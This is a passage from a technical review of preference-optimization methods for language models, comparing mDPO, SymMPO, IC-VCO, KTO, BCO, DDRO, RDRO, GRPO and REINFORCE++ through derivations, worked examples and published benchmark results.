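mDPO leaves out c, which changes only the weight of each update, from the correct σ(−(u + c)) to σ(−u). Liu and colleagues argue that mDPO therefore can't adjust the weight according to how well the reference model can interpret each image.

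The size of c depends on the replacement. In an invented example, the original photograph shows a red bus, a correct answer has reward 1 and any other has reward 0, β is 0.1, and the reference model answers correctly 90 percent of the time. The original photograph's β log Z is then 0.99.

| Replacement image | β log Z | c | Correct weight at the start | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An equally clear blue bus | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
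| A black image; "I can't tell" is correct, with probability 1% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| A black image; no answer earns a reward | 0 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Replacing the image with one that is just as easy to read leaves almost no error. Yin and colleagues assumed this situation when they ignored the constant for similar prompts in RPO. Destroying the image makes the error much larger.

Liu and colleagues' second objection is that an image swap never compares a right answer with a wrong answer to the same image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) raise a third objection in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. If a replacement image differs from the original in overall style, a model can tell the two apart without learning anything about the detail in question.

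### Two ways to give both answers the same prompt

Liu and colleagues' remedy, SymMPO, pairs each photograph with a similar one from the dataset and gives the second photograph its own correct answer. It then makes a DPO comparison between the two answers under each photograph, and the correct answer for that photograph must win. Each answer is a borrowed negative for the other photograph, as in the same-prompt version of IOPO, and both constants cancel. SymMPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss, anchor terms for both answers, and a small penalty on any difference between the two margins.

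Deng and colleagues' remedy, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), puts both images into one prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". It compares the two answers under this combined prompt, so they share a constant. It then reverses the roles by instructing the model to use the second image. The model sees both images while it learns which answer belongs to which image.

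Users mostly supply one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single-image comparisons. An additional term pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image preference, but only when the two-image preference is correct and more confident.

Deng and colleagues used an editing model to change only one detail of a photograph, such as an object's colour, so that the image pairs would be harder to tell apart. This produced 19,453 pairs. The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to their originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text.

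### Gains on hallucination tests

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. The table's first two columns give accuracy, and the last two give the percentage of answers with a hallucination, where lower is better.

| Model and training | HallusionBench | AMBER | MMHal-Bench | Object-HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
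| 7B, none | 41.71 | 71.8 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 40.21 | 71.3 | 49.0 | 12.9 |
| 7B, mDPO | 42.78 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 19.9 |
| 7B, SymMPO | 44.28 | 82.6 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| 13B, none | 43.48 | 71.3 | 59.4 | 51.2 |
| 13B, DPO | 39.50 | 69.2 | 45.8 | 15.4 |
| 13B, mDPO | 39.85 | 83.8 | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 13B, SymMPO | 44.55 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 20.4 |

The image swap worked on AMBER, which asks about objects, their attributes and their relations. mDPO beat DPO by 9.3 and 14.6 points on the two models despite the missing constant, and SymMPO beat mDPO by only another 2.0 and 1.1. On HallusionBench, which has 1,129 questions, SymMPO's lead over mDPO was small enough to be due to chance for the smaller model and about 2.3 standard errors for the larger one. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so SymMPO's leads there amount to seven and four answers.

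Plain DPO did best on Object-HalBench, where models have to give detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is their training data, which they built from automatic captions that tend to miss fine detail.

We can't credit SymMPO's advantage to the constant alone, because it also used a second correct answer for every pair and an additional penalty. Deng and colleagues' comparison is a useful check because they are a different team and ran the same methods on two newer models. The table shows their overall scores with generated and with edited replacement images. Each score is an average over five tests of hallucination and visual perception.

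| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave: generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave: edited | LLaVA-OneVision: generated | LLaVA-OneVision: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

Here mDPO and SymMPO differ by at most 0.2 points, and each leads twice. Deng and colleagues left out SymMPO's ordinary DPO term to keep the amount of labelled data equal, which may have weakened SymMPO. Even so, if the missing constant were a serious problem, mDPO should have fallen behind.

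IC-VCO scored highest in every column, beating the best earlier method by 0.3 to 1.2 points. On the first model, about two thirds of its lead over SymMPO with edited images comes from BLINK, a test of general visual perception. IC-VCO is the only one of these methods that trains on two images at once, which may help on BLINK regardless of the constant. On AMBER's questions about relations, the first model scored 70.5 after IC-VCO training, down from 74.5 before. Deng and colleagues point out that only 828 of their edits changed a relation.

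### How much harm the missing constant does

Deng and colleagues also tried to measure the harm directly. With one image per prompt, the image-swap loss scored 1.97 points below DPO on generated images and 0.56 points below on edited ones. But the constant is not the only difference between the two losses, because DPO compares two answers while the image-swap loss compares two images.

Deng and colleagues' second test comes closer to isolating it. They took IC-VCO's two-image prompts and regrouped the comparisons, so that each answer was compared with itself under the two instructions, "first image" and "second image". As the algebra of IOPO shows, both versions contain the same four log-ratios with the same signs, and their first updates are identical. They differ only in how training later weights the comparisons, which depends on the constant. The regrouped version did worse, but the drop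 was smaller than with single images. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the instruction alters the prompt much less than changing the image.

Pairing the swaps also helps explain why the harm is limited. If training includes both swaps, the loss omits c from one and −c from the other. When the two margins are similar, these errors mainly make both answers more likely under the prompt with the larger constant and less likely under the other. They have little effect on L11 + L22 − L12 − L21, which measures whether the model connects each answer with its own prompt.

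The errors can still lower the probability of the correct answer to the harder prompt. Anchor terms counteract this, so they may hide some of the damage in the published results. In IC-VCO, where the constants cancel, removing the anchor terms reduced performance by 2.2 points, more than removing any other part did. Falling probabilities were evidently a larger problem here than the constant was in the regrouping test.

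Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained SymMPO and mDPO with five kinds of replacement image, and SymMPO did better with all of them except plain black ones. Black images should make the two constants differ most, so mDPO should have been at its greatest disadvantage with them. Liu and colleagues attribute the exception to black images having no meaningful correct answer, which SymMPO needs for the second image.

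The choice of replacement images seems to matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the uncorrected loss but required the original image to beat three others at once. They picked the three from a large photo collection to be informative and different from one another. Averaged across five tests, their method improved all three models they trained more than DPO did. With three random photographs, the same loss did only slightly better than DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B and worse on the two Qwen models. In their experiments, mDPO did worse than DPO on all three models, but they ran it with its original settings, including a β of 0.1, while their own method used 0.5.

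## Good and bad answers without pairs

Some datasets contain no comparisons. Each prompt has a single answer, which a user or paid rater has marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A training method can make the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely, but it needs a standard for deciding when an answer's probability has changed enough. The usual methods apply one standard to every prompt, which makes them a form of cross-prompt comparison and causes problems when some prompts are harder than others.

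Unlike a preference pair, a single label requires only one answer, and people can supply it while using a chat assistant. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe such labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a small set of pairs to set a reward threshold, then uses that threshold to label a much larger set of single answers. Proximalized Preference Optimization also accepts single labels.

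### How KTO values a single answer

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome z against a reference point z0, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In experiments with gambles for money, the median person's value function was

value of a gain = (z − z0)^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88

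Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point but replaced the powers with the logistic function, because the powers made training numerically unstable. In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio:

value of a good answer = λ_good × σ( β × (log-ratio − z0) )

value of a bad answer = λ_bad × σ( β × (z0 − log-ratio) )

The loss for each answer is its λ minus its value. Both λs are 1 by default. If a dataset has ten bad answers for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising λ_good to between 10 and 15, so that the good answers have at least as much total weight as the bad ones.

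With m = β × (log-ratio − z0), the weight on an answer's update is proportional to σ(m) × (1 − σ(m)). The weight is largest when the log-ratio equals z0 and shrinks in both directions. If β = 0.1 and z0 = 1, a good answer with a log-ratio of +6 has a weight of 0.235, close to the maximum of 0.25. A good answer with a log-ratio of −50 has a weight of only 0.006, whereas DPO would give a pair with an equally wrong margin a weight of 0.99. KTO therefore learns almost nothing from examples that strongly contradict the model. That helps if the label is wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make the model fail to learn from difficult but correct examples.

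### A reference point from mismatched answers

In theory, z0 is the KL divergence on the given prompt, which has to be measured on the trained model's own answers. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so KTO instead takes a small batch and shifts the answers by one place. Prompt 1 then goes with answer 2, prompt 2 with answer 3, and the last prompt with answer 1. KTO averages the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as z0 for every example in the batch. For example, if four mismatched combinations have log-ratios of +3, −1, +2 and 0, then z0 is 1.

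Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid matching prompts with their own answers because answers in such datasets are often unusually good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The mismatched answers are the same kind of text as borrowed negatives, but KTO only measures their probabilities and does not train the model to lower them.

The reference point, z0, is meant to stop a model from raising a good answer's value simply by making that answer more likely after every prompt. If the model does this, z0 rises too and the value stays the same. However, KTO treats z0 as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z0 affects only the size of each update, which always pushes good answers up and bad answers down.

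Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (BCO), instead set the reference point halfway between the average implicit reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones, and replace KTO's 1 − σ with −log σ. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that averaging all the rewards in a batch lets the reference point drift towards the more common label, so they keep a separate running average for each label and use the midpoint.

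### The comparison hidden in a shared standard

Suppose a good answer to one prompt has implicit reward a, a bad answer to another has implicit reward b, and both face the reference point d. Training pushes a above d and b below d, and so pushes a above b. Jung and colleagues make this precise with an inequality:

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a − d) − log σ(d − b)

They use it to show that their loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss for two answers to one prompt. But the inequality holds for any three numbers, so it also covers every pair of a good and a bad answer in the dataset. A low loss on single labels therefore guarantees a low loss on all these comparisons, including the cross-prompt ones that RPO makes explicitly. A similar inequality holds for KTO, with 1 − σ in place of −log σ.

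KTO's theoretical reference point would remove the prompt constant. For the ideal model π_opt, subtracting the KL divergence on the same prompt gives

β × (log-ratio − z0) = r(x, y) − average reward of π_opt's answers to x

Both terms on the left contain log Z(x), so it cancels. The practical estimate uses the same z0 for every prompt in the batch, so log Z(x) remains. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the related result that, if the reference point stays fixed, two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give different KTO values, even though they are equivalent for DPO.

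### KTO's results in 2024

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs and labelled each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. They trained Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO had similar win rates. Without fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant on two of them. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

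They also trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
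| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ instead of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. KTO's lead of 13.5 points over DPO would then be about 2.7 standard errors. In the last row, where KTO uses −log σ, which keeps a large weight on examples that the model gets badly wrong, it scored about the same as DPO. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the shape of the loss, which DPO could also adopt, rather than from working without pairs. Fixing the reference point at zero had a smaller effect.

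In another experiment, researchers trained Mistral-7B on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9 percent of 214 comparisons, and DPO's in 62.1 percent, a lead of about 2.4 standard errors for KTO. With GPT-4 as judge, the figures were 65.2 and 60.0 percent, a difference that was not significant. On Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good answers and raised λ_good to compensate. Later work builds on KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual.

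### Learning the distribution of good answers

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, set a different goal. Suppose the reference model writes many answers to a prompt and raters mark a share t of them as good. Let p_good and p_bad be the distributions of the good and the bad answers. Then

π_ref(y|x) = t × p_good(y|x) + (1 − t) × p_bad(y|x)

Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) aims to train a model that equals p_good, so that it gives the reference model's good answers in their original proportions and none of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule,

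p_good(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × P(good given x and y) / P(good given x)

This has the same form as the formula for π_opt, with the prompt's share of good answers in place of Z(x). Higuchi and Suzuki assume this share is the same number t for every prompt, which amounts to assuming that every prompt has the same constant.

The density ratio that gives the method its name is g = p_bad / p_good. Rearranging the mixture formula and putting the trained model π in the place of p_good gives

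g = (π_ref/π − t) / (1 − t)

loss = average of log(1 + g) over good answers + average of log(1 + 1/g) over bad answers

This is the loss of a classifier that tries to tell good answers from bad ones. Write ρ for π/π_ref, the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. With t = 0.5, the loss on a good answer is log 2 − log ρ, which is ordinary imitation. The loss on a bad answer is −log(1 − ρ/2), which pushes its log-probability down with strength ρ/(2 − ρ). This strength is 1 at the start and 19 when ρ reaches 1.9, and grows without limit as ρ approaches 2. A 200-token answer doubles in probability if its average token becomes 0.35 percent more likely, so a bad answer can easily drift into this range while the model is learning from other answers.

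Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient and suppressed them by applying log σ to each example's loss. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) object in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that the theoretical guarantee does not apply to the altered loss. They trace the instability to g, which has no upper limit because some bad answers may hardly ever occur among the good ones.

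### A ratio with an upper limit

Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO) compares the good answers with the whole mixture:

relative ratio = p_good / (α × p_good + (1 − α) × p_bad)

Here α is the share of good answers, which Higuchi and Suzuki call t. The ratio can't exceed 1/α. If half of the reference model's answers are good, for example, removing all the bad ones can at most double the probability of each good one. Since the mixture is the reference model, the trained model's version of the ratio is simply ρ. With L for the log-ratio, log ρ, the losses are

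good answer: (1 + α) × log(1 + e^L) − L

bad answer: (1 − α) × log(1 + e^L)

The upward push on a good answer is 1 − (1 + α)σ(L), which falls to zero at ρ = 1/α and turns mildly downward beyond that. The push on a bad answer is (1 − α)σ(L), which never exceeds 1 − α. Therefore, no single example's weight can cause a spike. The limit also keeps the model close to the reference, so RDRO needs no β. With α = 0.5, a good answer's log-ratio should stop at 0.69, well below the +2 in the first section's worked pair.

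### What statistical consistency promises

A method is statistically consistent if the trained model approaches its target as data grows without limit. DPO lacks this guarantee when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, for instance when they are circular. Density-ratio methods avoid this problem because raters never compare answers, so their labels cannot form a cycle.

DDRO and RDRO both target p_good. With N good and M bad answers, the proven upper limit on the squared error is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√M, assuming that the model can represent p_good and that training finds the minimum of the loss. DDRO's limit also contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any possible good answer. For answers of a few hundred tokens, m is so small that the limit is too large to be useful for any real dataset. RDRO's limit has no such factor. But both limits apply to errors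 in the probabilities of whole answers. These errors are tiny whatever the model does, so a very small error is only weak evidence that the model gives good answers.

The theorems also require labelled answers from the reference model, but the experiments used existing datasets of answers by other models. The theorems further assume that the good and bad examples have the same distribution of prompts. If raters label the reference model's answers without selecting among them, this is equivalent to the assumption that the share of good answers is constant across prompts. A prompt with few good answers will be rarer among the good examples than among the bad ones. Jung and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up data would consist mostly of writing prompts, and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding prompts.

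### When a hard prompt collects the bad labels

An invented dataset shows what can go wrong. It has an easy prompt and a hard prompt, and the reference model nearly always gives one of two answers to each, with equal probability. Raters label every answer 50 times. They give 100 good and 100 bad labels in total, but 80 of the bad ones are for answers to the hard prompt.

| | Easy, better answer | Easy, worse answer | Hard, better answer | Hard, worse answer |
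|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | 45 and 5 | 35 and 15 | 15 and 35 | 5 and 45 |
| KTO's first update (good minus bad labels) | +40 | +20 | −20 | −40 |
| The same after reweighting the bad labels | +25 | −25 | +6.25 | −6.25 |
| Probability that minimises RDRO's loss (α = 0.5) | 55% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability under p_good | 56% | 44% | 75% | 25% |

KTO correctly favours the better answer to each prompt over the worse one. But it also raises the probability of the worse answer to the easy prompt and lowers that of the better answer to the hard prompt. The reference point cannot correct this, because it never changes the direction of an update. On the hard prompt, KTO's loss is lowest when both answers have zero probability and unrated answers have all of it.

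RDRO has a similar but milder problem. It comes close to its target on the easy prompt, but on the hard prompt it leaves 60 percent of the probability to unrated answers. DDRO's original loss also gives 30 and 10 percent on the hard prompt. Estimating a separate α for each prompt, as Takahashi and colleagues suggest, would not help here on its own. With α = 0.2 for the hard prompt, the two probabilities would fall to 24 and 7 percent, because the bad labels still outnumber the good ones by four to one.

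Pairing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. If a developer matched each prompt's good answers with its bad ones at random, the chosen answer would be the better one in 79 percent of the pairs whose answers differ in quality, for both the easy and the hard prompt. Every pair pushes one answer up and another down, so the prompt's difficulty doesn't affect the balance between the two.

BCO restores this balance by multiplying the loss on each bad answer by its prompt's frequency among the good examples divided by that prompt's frequency among the bad ones. This factor is 4 for the easy prompt and 0.25 for the hard one, which gives the third row of the table. In practice, Jung and colleagues estimate it with a small text-embedding model and logistic regression. The drawback is that the hard prompt has only a quarter of the easy prompt's influence. If a prompt never received a good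 answer, its factor would be zero and the model would learn nothing from it.

A developer could also measure each prompt's difficulty directly, by averaging the rewards of several sampled answers. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) does this and finds that the resulting ranking of prompts carries over to some extent from one model to another. But sampling and scoring several answers adds back much of the work that single labels save.

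### Paired and unpaired training on the same data

Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets. One has a single labelled answer per prompt, with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad answers. The other was made by splitting preference pairs, so they could also run DPO on the original pairs. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

| Data and method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 8B |
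|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt: KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One answer per prompt: DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| One answer per prompt: RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs: KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs: DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs: RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Original pairs: DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

DPO did better than the unpaired methods on both Qwen models, while RDRO did better than DPO on both Llama models. With 805 test prompts, a score near 10 percent has a standard error of about one point, so several of these gaps could be due to chance. RDRO's lead over DDRO is also small. RDRO's lead over KTO on the largest model is too big to be due to chance, but the researchers used the same learning rate for every method, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

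In Higuchi and Suzuki's earlier experiments with Pythia and LLaMA models, DDRO trained on split pairs beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points and roughly matched it on four other tests. On a dataset without pairs, KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by 14 to 15 points on all four models, a gap they describe as slight, but DDRO did better on TruthfulQA. KTO beat DDRO in one paper and lost to it in the other, which suggests that training settings and base models matter at least as much as the loss function.

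KTO doesn't always outperform DPO either. Jung and colleagues found that, on split pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. Their loss, with its halfway reference point, performed about as well as DPO. The unpaired form of RPO also scored close to DPO on several tests.

Removing the pairing therefore often does little harm to performance, but splitting pairs gives the good and bad answers exactly the same prompts. Keeping one answer per prompt at random, or discarding good answers at random, also leaves the two sets of prompts similar. These tests show that a model can learn without knowing which answers belong together, but they do not reproduce the imbalance that real users would create. Jung and colleagues came closer with three datasets in which the good and bad answers had different prompts, and they report that BCO, with its reweighting,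 did better than the alternatives on both models they trained. The labels still came from UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores, with 5 counting as good and anything lower as bad, rather than from people using an assistant.

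## Groups of sampled answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training instead of reading them from a dataset. A checker or a reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To decide which scores are high, the algorithm can again compare answers within a prompt, using the average score of other answers to the same prompt, or across prompts, using the average over a whole batch of prompts.

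### How GRPO scores a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares within the prompt. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO avoids the cost of a critic by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and using the group's average. An answer's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

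Every token in the answer gets this advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. In mathematics and coding, the reward is usually 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

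Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Averaged over the group, the update is

0.433 × (∇ log π of the correct answer − average ∇ log π of the wrong answers)

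The 0.433 is again the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the multiplier equals the standard deviation for any group of G answers with k correct. Its value is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when half the answers are right.

If all four answers score the same, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty still affects the update. The model therefore doesn't learn to avoid the answers when all four are wrong. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces such a group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. For p = 5 percent and groups of eight, this probability is 66 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would have equal scores on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. DAPO,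 a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

Uniform groups may also explain a failure in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that the 30 prompts soon produced only uniform groups because training repeated each one about 80 times. It didn't measure how often groups were uniform.

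Subtracting the group's mean also removes any term shared by all rewards for a prompt, much as the prompt constant cancels in DPO. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) applies the same standardisation to the DPO implicit rewards of a group of answers, which removes both β log Z(x) and the factor β. It then trains the model to match these values to the standardised rewards. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 48.8 percent, compared with 35.3 percent for GRPO, although its answers were almost twice as long.

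### Normalising over a batch of prompts

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, replace the group's mean and standard deviation with those of the whole batch. This works even with one answer per prompt. For harder tasks, they propose a version that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation.

The table applies the three rules to a batch of two prompts. All four answers to the easy prompt are right, and one of the four answers to the hard prompt is right.

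| Advantage | Easy prompt, each correct answer | Hard prompt, correct answer | Hard prompt, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Batch mean and batch standard deviation | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 0 | +2.45 | −0.82 |

With the batch mean, the easy prompt's answers all get positive advantages, and the hard prompt's advantages add up to −3.1. Each prompt's results also affect the other's advantages. If the four easy answers had been wrong, the hard prompt's correct answer would have had an advantage of 2.65 instead of 0.77. In practice, batches contain a thousand answers or more, so no single prompt changes the mean much, but the overall difficulty of the batch does.

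This looks like the problem that KTO has with hard prompts, where most labels are bad and good answers can lose probability. But fresh sampling largely removes it. Suppose the model gives the right answer to the hard prompt 25 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 75 percent of the time, so the four samples match its probabilities. Lowering the wrong answer three times also raises the right one. In terms of the log-odds of the right answer, the upward push per sample is

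(0.77 × 0.75 + 3 × 1.29 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.39

compared with 0.43 under GRPO. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's advantages pushes each answer in proportion to how often the model writes it, and on average these pushes cancel. A fixed dataset has no such balance, because its answers don't occur in the model's own proportions.

The cancellation holds only on average. In a single update, the frequencies of the sampled answers rarely match their probabilities, so the batch mean leaves more noise than the group mean. Hu and colleagues recommend the mixed version for tasks such as tool use, where many samples are uninformative.

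The mixed version differs from GRPO only in the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. A group of eight answers with one correct has 66 percent of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44 percent with a shared standard deviation. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts relatively more influence than the mixed version does. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so it has the same relative weights as the mixed version.

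Hu and colleagues also warn that GRPO's advantages can explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. This is not a serious danger with rewards of 0 and 1, since the update shrinks as the group approaches agreement. But with rewards on a continuous scale, tiny differences can produce large advantages. For example, four answers with scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

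### Direct comparisons

Hu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on several tasks.

| Task | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama-3-8B (Arena-Hard score) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles (average score) | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math: MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| The same model: AMC 2023 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| The same model: AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics with Python, Qwen2.5-7B (average; mixed version) | 22.6 | 24.1 |

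Comparing answers to the same prompt brought no visible benefit on chat, where GRPO sampled four answers per prompt and REINFORCE++ sampled one. The mathematics results are close. AIME, a competition for American high-school students, has only 30 questions a year, so a difference of 2 points is less than one question. The clearest difference is on the logic puzzles, where GRPO did about as well as REINFORCE++ on easy puzzles but worse on harder ones.

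Their most striking result comes from training on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95 percent on these questions and 0 percent on those of 2025. REINFORCE++ reached 71 percent on the training questions and 2.5 percent on the new ones, and it solved 40 percent of the new ones at least once in 16 attempts. These last two figures imply that it solved about 12 new questions, each about once in 16 attempts. GRPO clearly memorised its training set, but these few successes are weak evidence that REINFORCE++ learned to solve new problems.

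Evidence from other teams suggests the effect is small. Hu and colleagues cite a large study, ScaleRL, which found normalisation over the batch slightly better than normalisation within the prompt. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO's average scores ranged from 1.0 point lower than GRPO's to 1.6 points higher. Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently, so even these gaps are not due to the standard deviation alone.

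### GRPO as a set of pairs

The update for the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 compares the correct answer with the average of the three wrong ones. It can also be written as three pairs, each matching the correct answer with a different wrong one and weighted by 0.433 / 3 = 0.144. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives this form for groups with any number of correct answers. DPO's gradient has the same form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two gradients differ only in the positive weights on the pairs if rewards are 0 or 1 and nothing is clipped.

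*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and that a larger group only supplies more samples of each. The usual explanation for large groups is instead that they give an accurate estimate of the average reward.

They argue that subtracting one answer's gradient from another's removes some of the random variation, because two answers to one prompt come from the same model and their gradients should have much in common. If the gradients have a correlation of ρ, the best possible weighting multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². But GRPO gives the two sides equal weight, so if both gradients are equally variable, subtraction reduces the variance only when ρ is above 0.5. The gradient of a wrong answer to another prompt would presumably be less correlated, which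 is a reason to compare answers to the same prompt, independent of the prompt constant.

Within a single update, GRPO and DPO differ most in their weights. DPO's weight on a pair depends on how well the model already separates the two answers, whereas GRPO's weight depends only on how many answers in the group were right. GRPO therefore gives a wrong answer the same weight whether the model is very likely or very unlikely to produce it again.

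### Two answers instead of sixteen

If the contrast matters most, two answers per prompt should be enough. Their advantages are +1 and −1 when one is right and the other wrong, and zero when their rewards are equal. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, a correct answer has a wrong partner with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. Likewise, a wrong answer's average advantage is −p. Dr. GRPO would give these same advantages in a very large group, so a pair provides a noisy estimate of them.

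Wu and colleagues trained three models with groups of 2 and 16 answers on two sets of mathematics problems. The scores below are averages of their single-attempt results on five mathematics tests.

| Model and training set | Before training | 2 answers | 16 answers | Hours, 2 and 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 and 9.3 |
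| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 and 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1 percent of the performance with 12.5 percent of the samples and 21 percent of the training time. The 98.1 percent includes ability that the models had before training. Groups of two achieved about 94 percent of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. Even this lower figure is hard to explain if GRPO depends on an accurate average.

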